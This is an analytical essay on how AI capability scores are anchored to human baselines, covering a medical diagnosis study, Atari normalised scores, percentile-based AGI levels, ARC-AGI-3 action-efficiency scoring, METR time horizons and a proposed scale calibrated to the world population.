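Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through a medical case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests as a doctor would. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The physicians, 21 American and British generalists, got 19.9 percent right. They had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues, specialists or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

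In October 2026, Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science*. This time the generalists could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) gives the results, including for a second set of more typical emergency cases.

| Test | MAI-DxO | Generalists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, 2025, no reference materials | 85% | 19.9% | 4.3 |
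| Difficult cases, 2026, with reference materials | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases, 2026 | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

The AI's score on difficult cases barely changed between the two versions, but it was more than four times the physicians' rate when they had no reference materials and just over twice their rate when they did. The materials probably account for much of this difference, but the two versions may have differed in other ways, so we can't credit the materials with all 16 points.

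The two sides also had very different kinds of help. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), MAI-DxO makes one AI model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions. Its human opponents were generalists rather than a hospital team, so five physicians who divided the work in the same way would have been a closer match.

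One case shows why the third role helps. The patient had suffered months of falls and weak legs, with bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5, working without the panel, focused on nerve disorders and ordered a series of tests without finding the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums and tooth loss to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and low-fruit diet, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy. In a human team, a second physician might have prevented the same mistake.

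Specialists would probably have done better than generalists on cases in their own field, but it is unclear how much better, because the human group in these comparisons consisted of generalists. Choosing the right specialist is also difficult. A neurologist might have focused on the scurvy patient's weak legs, as GPT-5 did, and someone would already have had to suspect a nutritional problem to refer the patient to the right specialist.

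By a rough calculation, if every difficult case went to the right specialist, those specialists would need to be right 83 percent of the time to equal MAI-DxO. If one case in five went to the wrong specialist, who did no better than a generalist with reference materials, specialists on the remaining cases would need to be right about 95 percent of the time. That is a demanding target, but consulting one another might help them reach it.

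The study therefore supports the specific claim that MAI-DxO was far better than generalists with reference materials at diagnosing difficult cases from a written record. This could matter a great deal to a patient who has no access to a specialist. The study is weaker evidence about large hospitals, where a generalist would refer such a case to a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not establish the effect on patients, and that Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

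### A moving target

Better schooling, textbooks and instruments raise what a given group of people can do, and now AI does too. Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work, from writing questions to drafting reports, while keeping people involved in everything it does for clients. An organised team of forecasters in 2026 may therefore already be partly AI. The median adult is also harder to measure, because people who take a test online can paste the questions into a chatbot. If many participants do this without telling the researchers, the baseline will rise and the study will partly be comparing one AI system with another.

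Banning AI gives a baseline for unaided people, which is needed to test whether a machine has overtaken human thinking. It is less useful for deciding whether to employ a person with AI or AI alone, since that comparison requires giving people the tools they would really use. The rule of equal tools then fails, because people who can consult the system they are competing with can guarantee a tie by copying its answers.

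Researchers can keep the human baseline fixed or measure it again, and the choice can change whether an AI system outscores people. Suppose people solve 50 percent of a set of problems in 2024 and, with better tools, 60 percent in 2026, while an AI system improves from 45 to 58 percent. The system now outscores the people of 2024 but not those of 2026. The old baseline is better for tracking the system's progress, because only the system's score changes, but the new one is better for deciding whether people or AI should do the work today. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace its extrapolation with a measured comparison.

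Genewein and colleagues fix the baseline for superintelligence by limiting their large groups of experts to 2010 technology and "cultural artifacts", which include education and textbooks. The limit does not apply to their standard for human-level AI, which is today's people and so changes over time.

Setting the baseline at experts from 2010 keeps it from changing over time, but nobody can measure it, because researchers can't recruit experts who have learned nothing since 2010, even if they take away people's chatbots. The comparison would also be unfair, because a current AI system has trained on material published since then. It could beat the experts on a question about a gene-editing method from 2012 simply because its training data described the method. The experts could make up for some of this by rediscovering part of what they lack during their ten years of work.

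The choice of baseline may not matter much for a rough definition of intelligence far beyond human level. But a measured score needs a baseline that researchers can collect, which means testing people at a known date with a known set of tools. Researchers could test one group with AI and a similar group without it to see how much of the result is due to the tools, then repeat both tests as the tools improve.

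## Can a score relative to humans measure systems that exceed them?

Researchers can measure a group of people, then use the result as a unit to report how far above or below it an AI system falls. Researchers using Atari games compared a system's points with those of a games tester, and a Google DeepMind scale uses the share of people a system beats. The ARC-AGI-3 test compares how many moves systems and people need to solve unfamiliar games, and the research organisation METR rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take skilled people. All four measures can show that a system has overtaken the people in the study, but they differ in how much they can show beyond that point.

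### Points in Atari games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program called DQN to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. A point in one game is worth nothing like a point in another, so they converted each result into a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the program's average points, "random" is the average from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the average of a professional games tester. Random play therefore scores 0 percent and the tester scores 100 percent. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 rounds of up to five minutes, without sound and without pausing.

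In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Random play earns 1.7 points, and DQN earned about 401. Later studies usually put the human tester's average at 30.5, which gives DQN a score of (401 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 1,390 percent. The 2015 paper reported an average of 31.8 points for the tester and a score of 1,327 percent for DQN.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed using world records as the baseline. The Breakout record is 864, so DQN's 401 points come to only 46 percent on that baseline. The usual score shows that DQN was far better than a tester with two hours' practice, but not that it was about half as good as the best player.

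The size of the unit also changes from game to game. In Video Pinball, random play earned 16,257 points and the tester 17,298, so a lead of 1,041 points over random play counted as 100 percent. DQN's 42,684 points came to 2,539 percent, nearly twice its percentage in Breakout, even though it earned only 2.5 times the tester's points in Video Pinball and almost 13 times in Breakout. The Video Pinball percentage was so high because DQN's lead over random play was divided by the tester's small one.

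Scores like this distort averages. An agent with 2,539 percent in one game and 0 in nine others averages 254 percent, although it plays only one game well. Some researchers therefore report the median score across games or cap each game's score at 100 percent. The cap stops one game from dominating the average, but it hides every difference between agents that beat the tester. This became a practical problem in 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 games of a larger set.

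AI GameStore, a newer collection of browser games, uses another solution, which *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes. It divides the agent's points in each game by the median person's, multiplies by 100 and limits the result to between 1 and 10,000. It then combines the scores from n games with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the nth root. An agent that scores 10,000 in one game and 1 in another has an ordinary average of about 5,000 but a geometric mean of 100, the same as the median person. In three runs on ten games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 120, 149 and 140 with the researchers' own software, so it was moderately ahead of the median of people who had two minutes per game.

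The Atari formula has no maximum, but some games limit the points an agent can earn. Breakout contains two walls worth 432 points each, so the record of 864 is also the highest possible score, and no agent can exceed about 2,990 percent. In a game that never ends, the percentage can keep rising without any improvement in play. An agent that never loses will collect about twice as many points if the researchers let it play twice as long, so an increase from 2,000 to 4,000 percent may reflect only a longer time limit.

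### The share of people a system beats

A percentile avoids the problem of unequal points because it depends only on rank:

percentile = 100 × (people who score below the system) / (people tested)

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) built a scale of AI progress on this idea in *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. Its performance levels above "no AI" are:

| Level | Standard |
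|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all people |

The scale rates breadth separately from performance, so a system can be superhuman at one narrow task without being generally capable. Morris and colleagues rate the chess program Deep Blue as Virtuoso, and the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superhuman.

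Suppose a system and 1,000 skilled adults take the same test. If the system beats 995 of them, it is at the 99.5th percentile and counts as Virtuoso. If it beats all 1,000, it is at the 100th percentile and can't go any higher, however much it improves. Better sampling would not remove this limit. Neither would spacing the levels logarithmically by population, which would only separate the rarest human abilities more finely.

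In chess, the Elo scale continues past the best human, so it can separate programs that a human percentile cannot. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest of any human player. Two programs rated 3,000 and 3,600 on the same scale would both be superhuman and at the 100th percentile. But the Elo formula predicts that the stronger program would take about 97 percent of the points in a match between them, a larger advantage than Carlsen at his peak would have had over a player rated 2,400.

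Chess is also unusual because its best players are well known, so a program that beats the champion can probably beat any other person. For most tasks, researchers have only a sample of people, which may not include the best in the world.

### Moves in an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, measures how efficiently an agent learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind the test, describes its 135 environments in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They are small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

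Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules learned so far. In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections across a line, and the player has to cover all the yellow targets. The third level adds a second mirror line that the player can move. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that cultural knowledge would help as little as possible.

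At least ten members of the public tried each environment at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at each game and was prompted to stop after 20 minutes. ARC Prize kept an environment only if at least two people completed every level.

To set the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they took, and picks the upper median. With either four or five finishers, this is the person in third place. The level score is then

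S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. Squaring makes waste expensive, so an agent that uses twice as many actions as the person gets 0.25, where a simple ratio would give 0.5. The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* has the square outside the brackets, which would allow a level score of 1.32. However, ARC Prize's scoring guide sets the maximum at 1.15, and Han and colleagues give the version above as that of the official scorer.

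The table shows what happens on a level where the human baseline is 20 actions.

| Agent's actions | (h/a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 19 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 18 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 100.00 | 1.15 |

An agent reaches the cap when it uses about 93 percent as many actions as the human, because 1/√1.15 is 0.933. Using even fewer actions does not raise its score.

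Later levels count for more in a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that completes only the first four can get at most 10/15, or 66.7 percent, however efficient it is. An agent can't score above 100 percent on any game, and its final score is the average over all games.

The extra 15 percent therefore only makes up for slower levels in the same game. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on levels 1 to 4, then takes 24 actions on the last level, where the baseline is 20. Its game score is 99.8 percent, compared with 89.8 percent if the cap were 1.00 per level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the cap used to be 1.00, and that one slow level could keep a player from getting the full score even if they had beaten the baseline by a wide margin on all the others.

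ARC Prize kept a cap to limit the effect of shortcuts on the score. If people need 20 actions and an agent exploits a flaw in the game to finish in two, its uncapped score of 100 would outweigh the scores on all the other levels. Video Pinball caused the same problem in the Atari average.

### From under 1 percent to 100 in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 percent in July. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100.00 percent.

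These scores depend on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra also used such an adapter when it got its perfect score.

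*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the adapter with the higher result, since the adapter contains no knowledge of the games and the model still has to work out the rules. Using the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing the model with people, who did not forget their reasoning after every move. But the standard harness is the same for every company's model, so it is better for comparing models with one another.

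A score of 100 percent on the test is well above what a typical human participant would get, because the baseline for each level includes only people who finished it. ARC Prize describes the test as 100 percent solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each game. In the 25 public games, participants finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players of one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another, called bp35, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two people.

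In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 objects that this scoring guarantees a high human score and prevents anyone from measuring superhuman performance. The objection about superhuman performance is right. momom2 also calls the test close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches the best human. That goes too far, because the baseline is a median finisher and an agent that needs twice as many actions still gets partial credit. The test distinguished well between models while they were below human level, but the leading models no longer are.

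### What the cap hides

The score does not show how far a system exceeds the human baseline, as results on two of the public games illustrate. Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a harness that lets it look back at stored images of earlier moves. It finished the game m0r0 in 219 actions, against a human baseline of 1,107, and bp35 in 521, against 651. It scored 100 in both games, although it was about five times as efficient as people in the first and only 1.25 times as efficient in the second.

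The score can also hide a difference between two systems. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 write small programs that predict how each game works. Their system scored 99.2 percent and used 57 percent of the human action total, while Han and colleagues' system scored 100.0 percent and used 43 percent. The scores differ by less than one point, although the *Schema* system took about a third more actions. Han and colleagues publish total actions next to the official score so that readers can tell such runs apart. They acknowledge that the models may have seen these public games in training, so the hidden games are a stronger test.

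ARC Prize also had to go back to the action counts to describe GPT-6 Astra's lead on the hidden games. In one run, the model used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Once a model understood the rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person or better, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game.

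Removing the cap would extend the scale, but not indefinitely, because every level has a shortest solution. If people need 20 actions and the shortest solution takes eight, no player can be more than 2.5 times as efficient as people, even with perfect knowledge of the rules. A player who doesn't know the rules usually needs some moves to learn them. Luck also matters more near the minimum. ARC Prize found at least one level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the best possible result.

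Counting actions also leaves out other work, such as thinking, retrying an answer internally and calling other software. GPT-6 Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but its 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Participants cost about $13 per attempted game, before the $5 bonus for a win.

### The time a task takes people

METR's time horizon uses human working time as its unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using about 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Others, such as rewriting a slow financial program to run on a graphics processor, take a working day.

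To measure the length of the tasks, METR hired people with relevant skills and an average of about five years' experience. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling about 2,500 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which nobody had been timed.

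AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time the task takes people, H is the agent's time horizon and β is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50 percent, whatever the value of β. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, the curve predicts:

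| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent success solves about half of the tasks that take humans an hour. The agent itself may finish in a few minutes, and it may always solve the same half and never the rest. The horizon is shorter when the required success rate is higher. Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes at 50 percent success, but only about 15 minutes at 80 percent. The 50 percent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

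Measuring tasks by how long they take humans gives different results depending on who is timed. When METR tested issues from its own software projects, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor an hour could therefore take a maintainer as little as about three minutes.

### When the timed tasks run out

The time horizon has no built-in maximum, because people can in principle do tasks that take months or years. The practical limit is the supply of tasks that someone has timed. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but many of the lengths were estimates. In February, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR called this estimate extremely noisy because the model had nearly exhausted the tasks.

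The top of that interval is 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. At one doubling every seven months, this is about 28 months of progress, so the model's position on the trend is very uncertain. The figure is also a poor guide to current models. It is for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring. Models released since then have done far better on those puzzles, though the puzzles are very different from software work.

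The uncertainty grows because estimating β requires tasks that the agent often fails, and researchers have no human times for those tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 percent of eight-hour tasks and nobody has timed anything longer. Its odds of success are 9 to 1, so (H/8)^β must equal 9. The horizon H is then 72 hours if β is 1, but 24 hours if β is 2.

Collecting human completion times is expensive. Suppose a task takes a person a month, or 160 hours, and half of the people who try it fail. Getting three completion times would require about six attempts. If the failed attempts last as long as the successful ones, that comes to 960 hours of work, or $96,000 at $100 an hour, for one task. A reliable curve needs many such tasks, and models may improve faster than people can finish the tasks.

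Human times are also less representative for long tasks. If ten people start a difficult task and three finish in six, seven and eight hours while the others give up, its recorded length is about seven hours, even though most of the group would have needed longer or might never have succeeded. ARC-AGI-3's baseline also leaves out people who never finished.

### Which scales keep going?

The table shows how each score would change if a system already ahead of people doubled its performance, measured in points, actions or the length of tasks it can complete.

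| Scale | Before | After | Where it stops distinguishing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Breakout | 401 points: 1,390% | 802 points: 2,780% | 864 points, the end of the game |
| Percentile | Beats everyone: 100 | Beats everyone: 100 | The best person in the group |
| ARC-AGI-3, one level | Half the human's actions: 1.15 | A quarter: 1.15 | About 93% of the human's actions |
| METR's time horizon | 8 hours | 16 hours | No fixed point, but the estimate weakens as timed tasks run out |

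Percentiles and ARC-AGI-3 scores have a ceiling at or just above human level. This makes them easy to interpret, because people have performed at or close to every level on the scale. They can show that a system has passed the people tested, but not by how much.

Atari scores and time horizons can both keep rising past the human baseline, but each has a different weakness there. A Breakout score of 2,780 percent doesn't correspond to anything the human tester did, although anyone could check it exactly by counting the agent's points. A horizon of 1,000 hours means a task that would take a skilled person about six months of full-time work. If nobody has timed a task that long, the human time is a forecast. The horizon is still more useful for judging what a system could do at work, provided that readers can see which task lengths were measured with people and which were estimated.

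Measuring scores relative to humans adds little when comparing two systems that are both ahead of people. Claude Opus 5 used 43 percent of the human total of actions and Claude Fable 5 used 57 percent, which ranks them the same way as their raw numbers of actions. We need human results to establish that both systems have passed people, but the systems' results on the same games show which is ahead.

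## Can a scale be anchored to the whole human population?

Human baselines usually come from particular groups of people, so scores measured against different groups are hard to compare. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the world population as the reference group. On their scale, the level of a test item depends on the share of the world population that could solve it. Nobody has tested the world population, so they used language models to estimate how it would perform.

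### Rating what an item demands

The proposal builds on ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a collection of test items rated by what they require. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated each of 16,108 items from 20 existing AI tests on 18 dimensions. Eleven dimensions are general abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are Atypicality (how unusual the task is) and Volume. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes Volume as proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the task.

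Each dimension has a written rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Combining ten easy additions into one item raises the item's Volume but not its level for quantitative reasoning.

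The language model GPT-4o rated the items. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900, and their consensus agreed well with GPT-4o's ratings (0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good). This shows that people and the model apply the rubrics in much the same way, but not how many people can solve an item at each level.

An AI system's ability on a dimension is the level of demand at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It got 90.5 percent on a school maths test whose typical item is at level 2, but only 13.3 percent on an olympiad test with demands of around 4 and 5. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that predictions based on the ratings were about 88 percent accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The ratings are therefore useful for predicting how AI systems perform, even without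 a link to human performance.

Zhou and colleagues suggested such a link. They roughly matched the five levels of knowledge to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education, and noticed that about one person in 10^(l−1) could solve an item at level l. They used this as a rule of thumb for every dimension and left a proper calibration to future work. Romero and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, attempted that calibration.

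### From a success rate to a level

If a share p of the world population would solve an item, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

The base, B, is the factor by which the share of people who can solve an item falls from one level to the next. With B = 10, an item everyone can solve is at level 0, one that 10 percent can solve is at level 1, and one that 1 percent can solve is at level 2. An item that half of humanity can solve is at level 0.3.

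Changing the base multiplies every level by the same number, like converting metres to feet. An item that one person in 10,000 can solve is therefore at twice the level of an item that one in 100 can solve, whatever the base.

Romero and colleagues also use a version that is half a level higher, L = log_B(√B/p), which puts the 1 percent item at level 2.5. This is close to the level given by another definition in ADeLe, based on how large a group must be to have a 95 percent chance that at least one member solves the item. For a 1 percent item, the group needs about 300 people, or roughly 10^2.5. The shift keeps the items in the same order but changes the ratios between their levels. The one-in-10,000 item moves to level 4.5, which is only 1.8 times 2.5. The original rule of thumb would put the 1 percent item at level 3, so a reported level is hard to interpret without its formula.

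A level also differs from a percentile. Suppose a quiz has 100 questions, and a different 1 percent of people knows the answer to each. Every question is at level 2, and every person gets one right. An AI system that answers half of them correctly scores 50 times as high as any person, yet its ability is 2, which could be misread as merely the top 1 percent.

### Asking language models about everyone else

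Romero and colleagues used text-only items from five sources:

| Source | People tested | Items used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, an international school assessment | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 in maths, reading and science |
| TIMSS, an international maths and science assessment | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 |
| ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests | Mostly students in the largest original sample, about 75% of them in the United States | 25 |
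| UK Biobank, a health study | British adults aged 40 to 69 | 13, with a two-minute limit for all of them |
| ReliabilityBench, a test of AI reliability | 189 residents of the United States and Britain | 401 |

They gave a language model the item, its correct answer, a description of the people tested and the share who succeeded. The model then estimated the share in a wider group. In one PISA item, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19 percent succeeded. They asked the model what percentage of the whole world would succeed under similar conditions, considering factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. At base 10, 19 percent puts the item at level 0.7. If the model estimated 8 percent for the world, the item would move to level 1.1.

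The researchers used five models, including GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3. They tried 27 versions of each prompt to check whether the wording mattered.

### Checking the estimates

Nobody knows the true success rates for the whole world population, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller version of the problem. They gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people or one country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who had taken the test. They could then compare the estimates with the real figures.

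The simplest alternative is to use the subgroup's figures without adjustment. If 60 percent of men solve an item, the estimate for everyone is also 60 percent. This often works well, partly because the subgroup is part of the full group.

| Test | Average error, five models | Average error, unadjusted | Correlation, five models | Correlation, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.95 |
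| TIMSS | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 is three percentage points. On ICAR, all five models reduced the error, and three improved the correlation. On TIMSS, two models had slightly smaller errors than the unadjusted figures, but none came close to the unadjusted correlation of 0.83, so the adjustment made the ranking of items worse. Results on PISA fell in between, with errors of 0.09 to 0.11 and correlations of 0.76 to 0.83.

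Romero and colleagues take the ICAR result as evidence that models can, in principle, generalise from a subgroup to a population, and they expect better models to work on more varied tests. That may be true, but ICAR is an easier case, because generalising from one group of ICAR test-takers to all of them is a much smaller step than generalising from ICAR test-takers to humanity.

The models also give different estimates for the world population. On ICAR, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the test-takers' real results by 17 points on average, and Grok's by 34. Some difference is expected, because the test-takers aren't typical of humanity. But these figures imply that the two models' estimates differ from each other by at least 17 points on average, and the data don't show which model is closer to the truth.

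Errors in percentage points are also a poor guide to accuracy on the hardest items. If the true rate is 50 percent, an estimate of 53 percent changes the level by less than 0.03. If the true rate is 1 percent, an estimate of 4 percent lowers the level from 2 to 1.4. A method with an average error of three points could therefore be excellent for easy items but misplace hard ones by more than half a level.

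Other research gives mixed evidence about whether language models can predict what people find hard. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models simulate classrooms of students answering maths questions. The simulated results correlated with those of real American students at up to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 in grades 4, 8 and 12. Models that were weaker at maths gave better predictions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested more than 20 models, with less success. Larger models were not reliably better, and high performance often made estimates worse because the models struggled to simulate a student's limitations. The models' estimates also agreed with one another but not with people's experience of difficulty, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

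*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that all the language models it tested had particular trouble labeling hard reading and writing questions, and that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. Romero and colleagues' models had an easier task because they started from a real group's success rate, but they still had to judge how much harder an item would be for people with less schooling than that group.

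### Countries where the method fails

The TIMSS result was poor overall, but it varied widely between countries. Romero and colleagues divided the countries into two clusters according to how well the estimates matched the real results. In one cluster, which includes the United States, England, Australia and Ireland, the correlation was about 0.59. In the other, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates were almost useless for ranking the items. The average errors in the two clusters were similar, at 0.14 and 0.15.

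Romero and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance. They argue that the method works for populations similar to those in the models' training data and gets worse as cultural distance increases, rather than being randomly unreliable. The pattern is suggestive, but they formed the clusters from the results themselves, so the clusters were bound to differ somewhat. Distance from the West also doesn't explain Finland's results well. Romero and colleagues suggest that the models misjudge the order in which Finnish, Korean and Singaporean schools teach topics.

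Either explanation is a serious problem for a world scale, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method worked best. An estimate for humanity therefore depends heavily on places where the method may fail.

Even perfect estimates would give large countries more influence. Suppose everyone in a country of 82 million people, and nobody else, knows a certain local custom. A question about it is at level 2, because 1 percent of the world can answer it. A similar question about a country of 8.2 million is at level 3, even though everyone in each country knows the answer. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that India and China can dominate the reference population and that small countries and minorities may be poorly represented.

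### What the fitted bases mean

Romero and colleagues used the estimates for the world population to check whether each step up in the ADeLe rubrics means that a tenth as many people can solve an item. For each dimension, they kept only the items whose level on that dimension was at least as high as on any other. They averaged the estimated difficulty of these items at each rubric level and fitted a straight line through the averages. If difficulty at base 10 rises by m per rubric level, the fitted base is 10^m.

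The table's third column shows how far the share of people who succeed would fall from level 1 to level 5 if the fitted line held throughout. R² measures how closely the averages follow the line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Dimension | Fitted base | Fall in success from level 1 to 5 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,000,000-fold | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | 87,000-fold | 0.86 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 2,000-fold | 0.64 |
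| Knowledge | 5.1 | 670-fold | 0.77 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.2 | 100-fold | 0.98 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 80-fold | 0.12 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 9-fold | 0.57 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 7-fold | 0.43 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 2.5-fold | 0.67 |

Under the original rule, every fall would be 10,000-fold. Romero and colleagues consider Metacognition and Knowledge well calibrated, but a 670-fold fall is only about a fifteenth of that size.

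They describe the bases for Comprehension and Spatial reasoning as about 1. At a base of exactly 1, the same share of people would solve the items at every level, and the formula would be undefined because there is no logarithm to base 1. At a base of 1.6, the levels separate people slightly. If 20 percent of people solve the items at level 1, about 12.5 percent solve those at level 2 and 8 percent those at level 3. An AI system therefore passes few additional people when it moves up a level in Comprehension, but a great many when it moves up a level in Volume.

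A base could be low even if people differ considerably in comprehension. The rubric may describe features of a text that make little difference to readers, or the school tests may contain too few hard texts. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some of the existing levels down and finding harder items for levels 4 and 5. Guessing can also flatten the line. A quarter of people who guess at random on a four-option question will get it right, so even an impossible question would be at about level 0.6. The base would also be lower if the language models underestimate how hard the most difficult items are for people.

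The high bases are uncertain for other reasons. A strict time limit, such as UK Biobank's two minutes for 13 questions, can make long items look harder than they would be with enough time. For understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, with higher-level items appearing easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to having too few examples at levels 3 and 4.

Adjusting the bases also doesn't make equal levels equivalent, because the lines start at different heights. According to the fitted lines, people are about 13 times less likely to solve a level-1 item in Spatial reasoning than one in Volume. A full conversion has to use each line's slope and starting height.

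### Where the scale runs out of people

The rarest success that anyone could observe is by one person out of about 8.2 billion. At base 10, this gives

−log₁₀(1 / 8,200,000,000) ≈ 9.9

At base 32, the same item is at level 6.6. The half-level version raises these figures to 10.4 and 7.1. At Knowledge's base of 5.1, the limit is about level 14, and at Comprehension's base of 1.6, it is about level 49. All of these levels describe an item that exactly one person can solve, so the higher limits don't extend the scale to harder items.

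Above the limit, p no longer corresponds to anything observable. At base 10, one person in a trillion could solve a level-12 item, which is about 0.008 people in today's world. Testing people couldn't distinguish that item from a level-15 item, because everyone would fail both. Including everyone who has ever lived, perhaps 100 billion people, would raise the limit by only about one level.

One could instead treat p as the chance that a random person succeeds on a single attempt, including by luck. This chance can be smaller than one in 8.2 billion, but it may not depend on ability. For example, a guess at a random six-digit code has a one in a million chance of being right, which puts the task at level 6, but a more intelligent person is no more likely to guess correctly.

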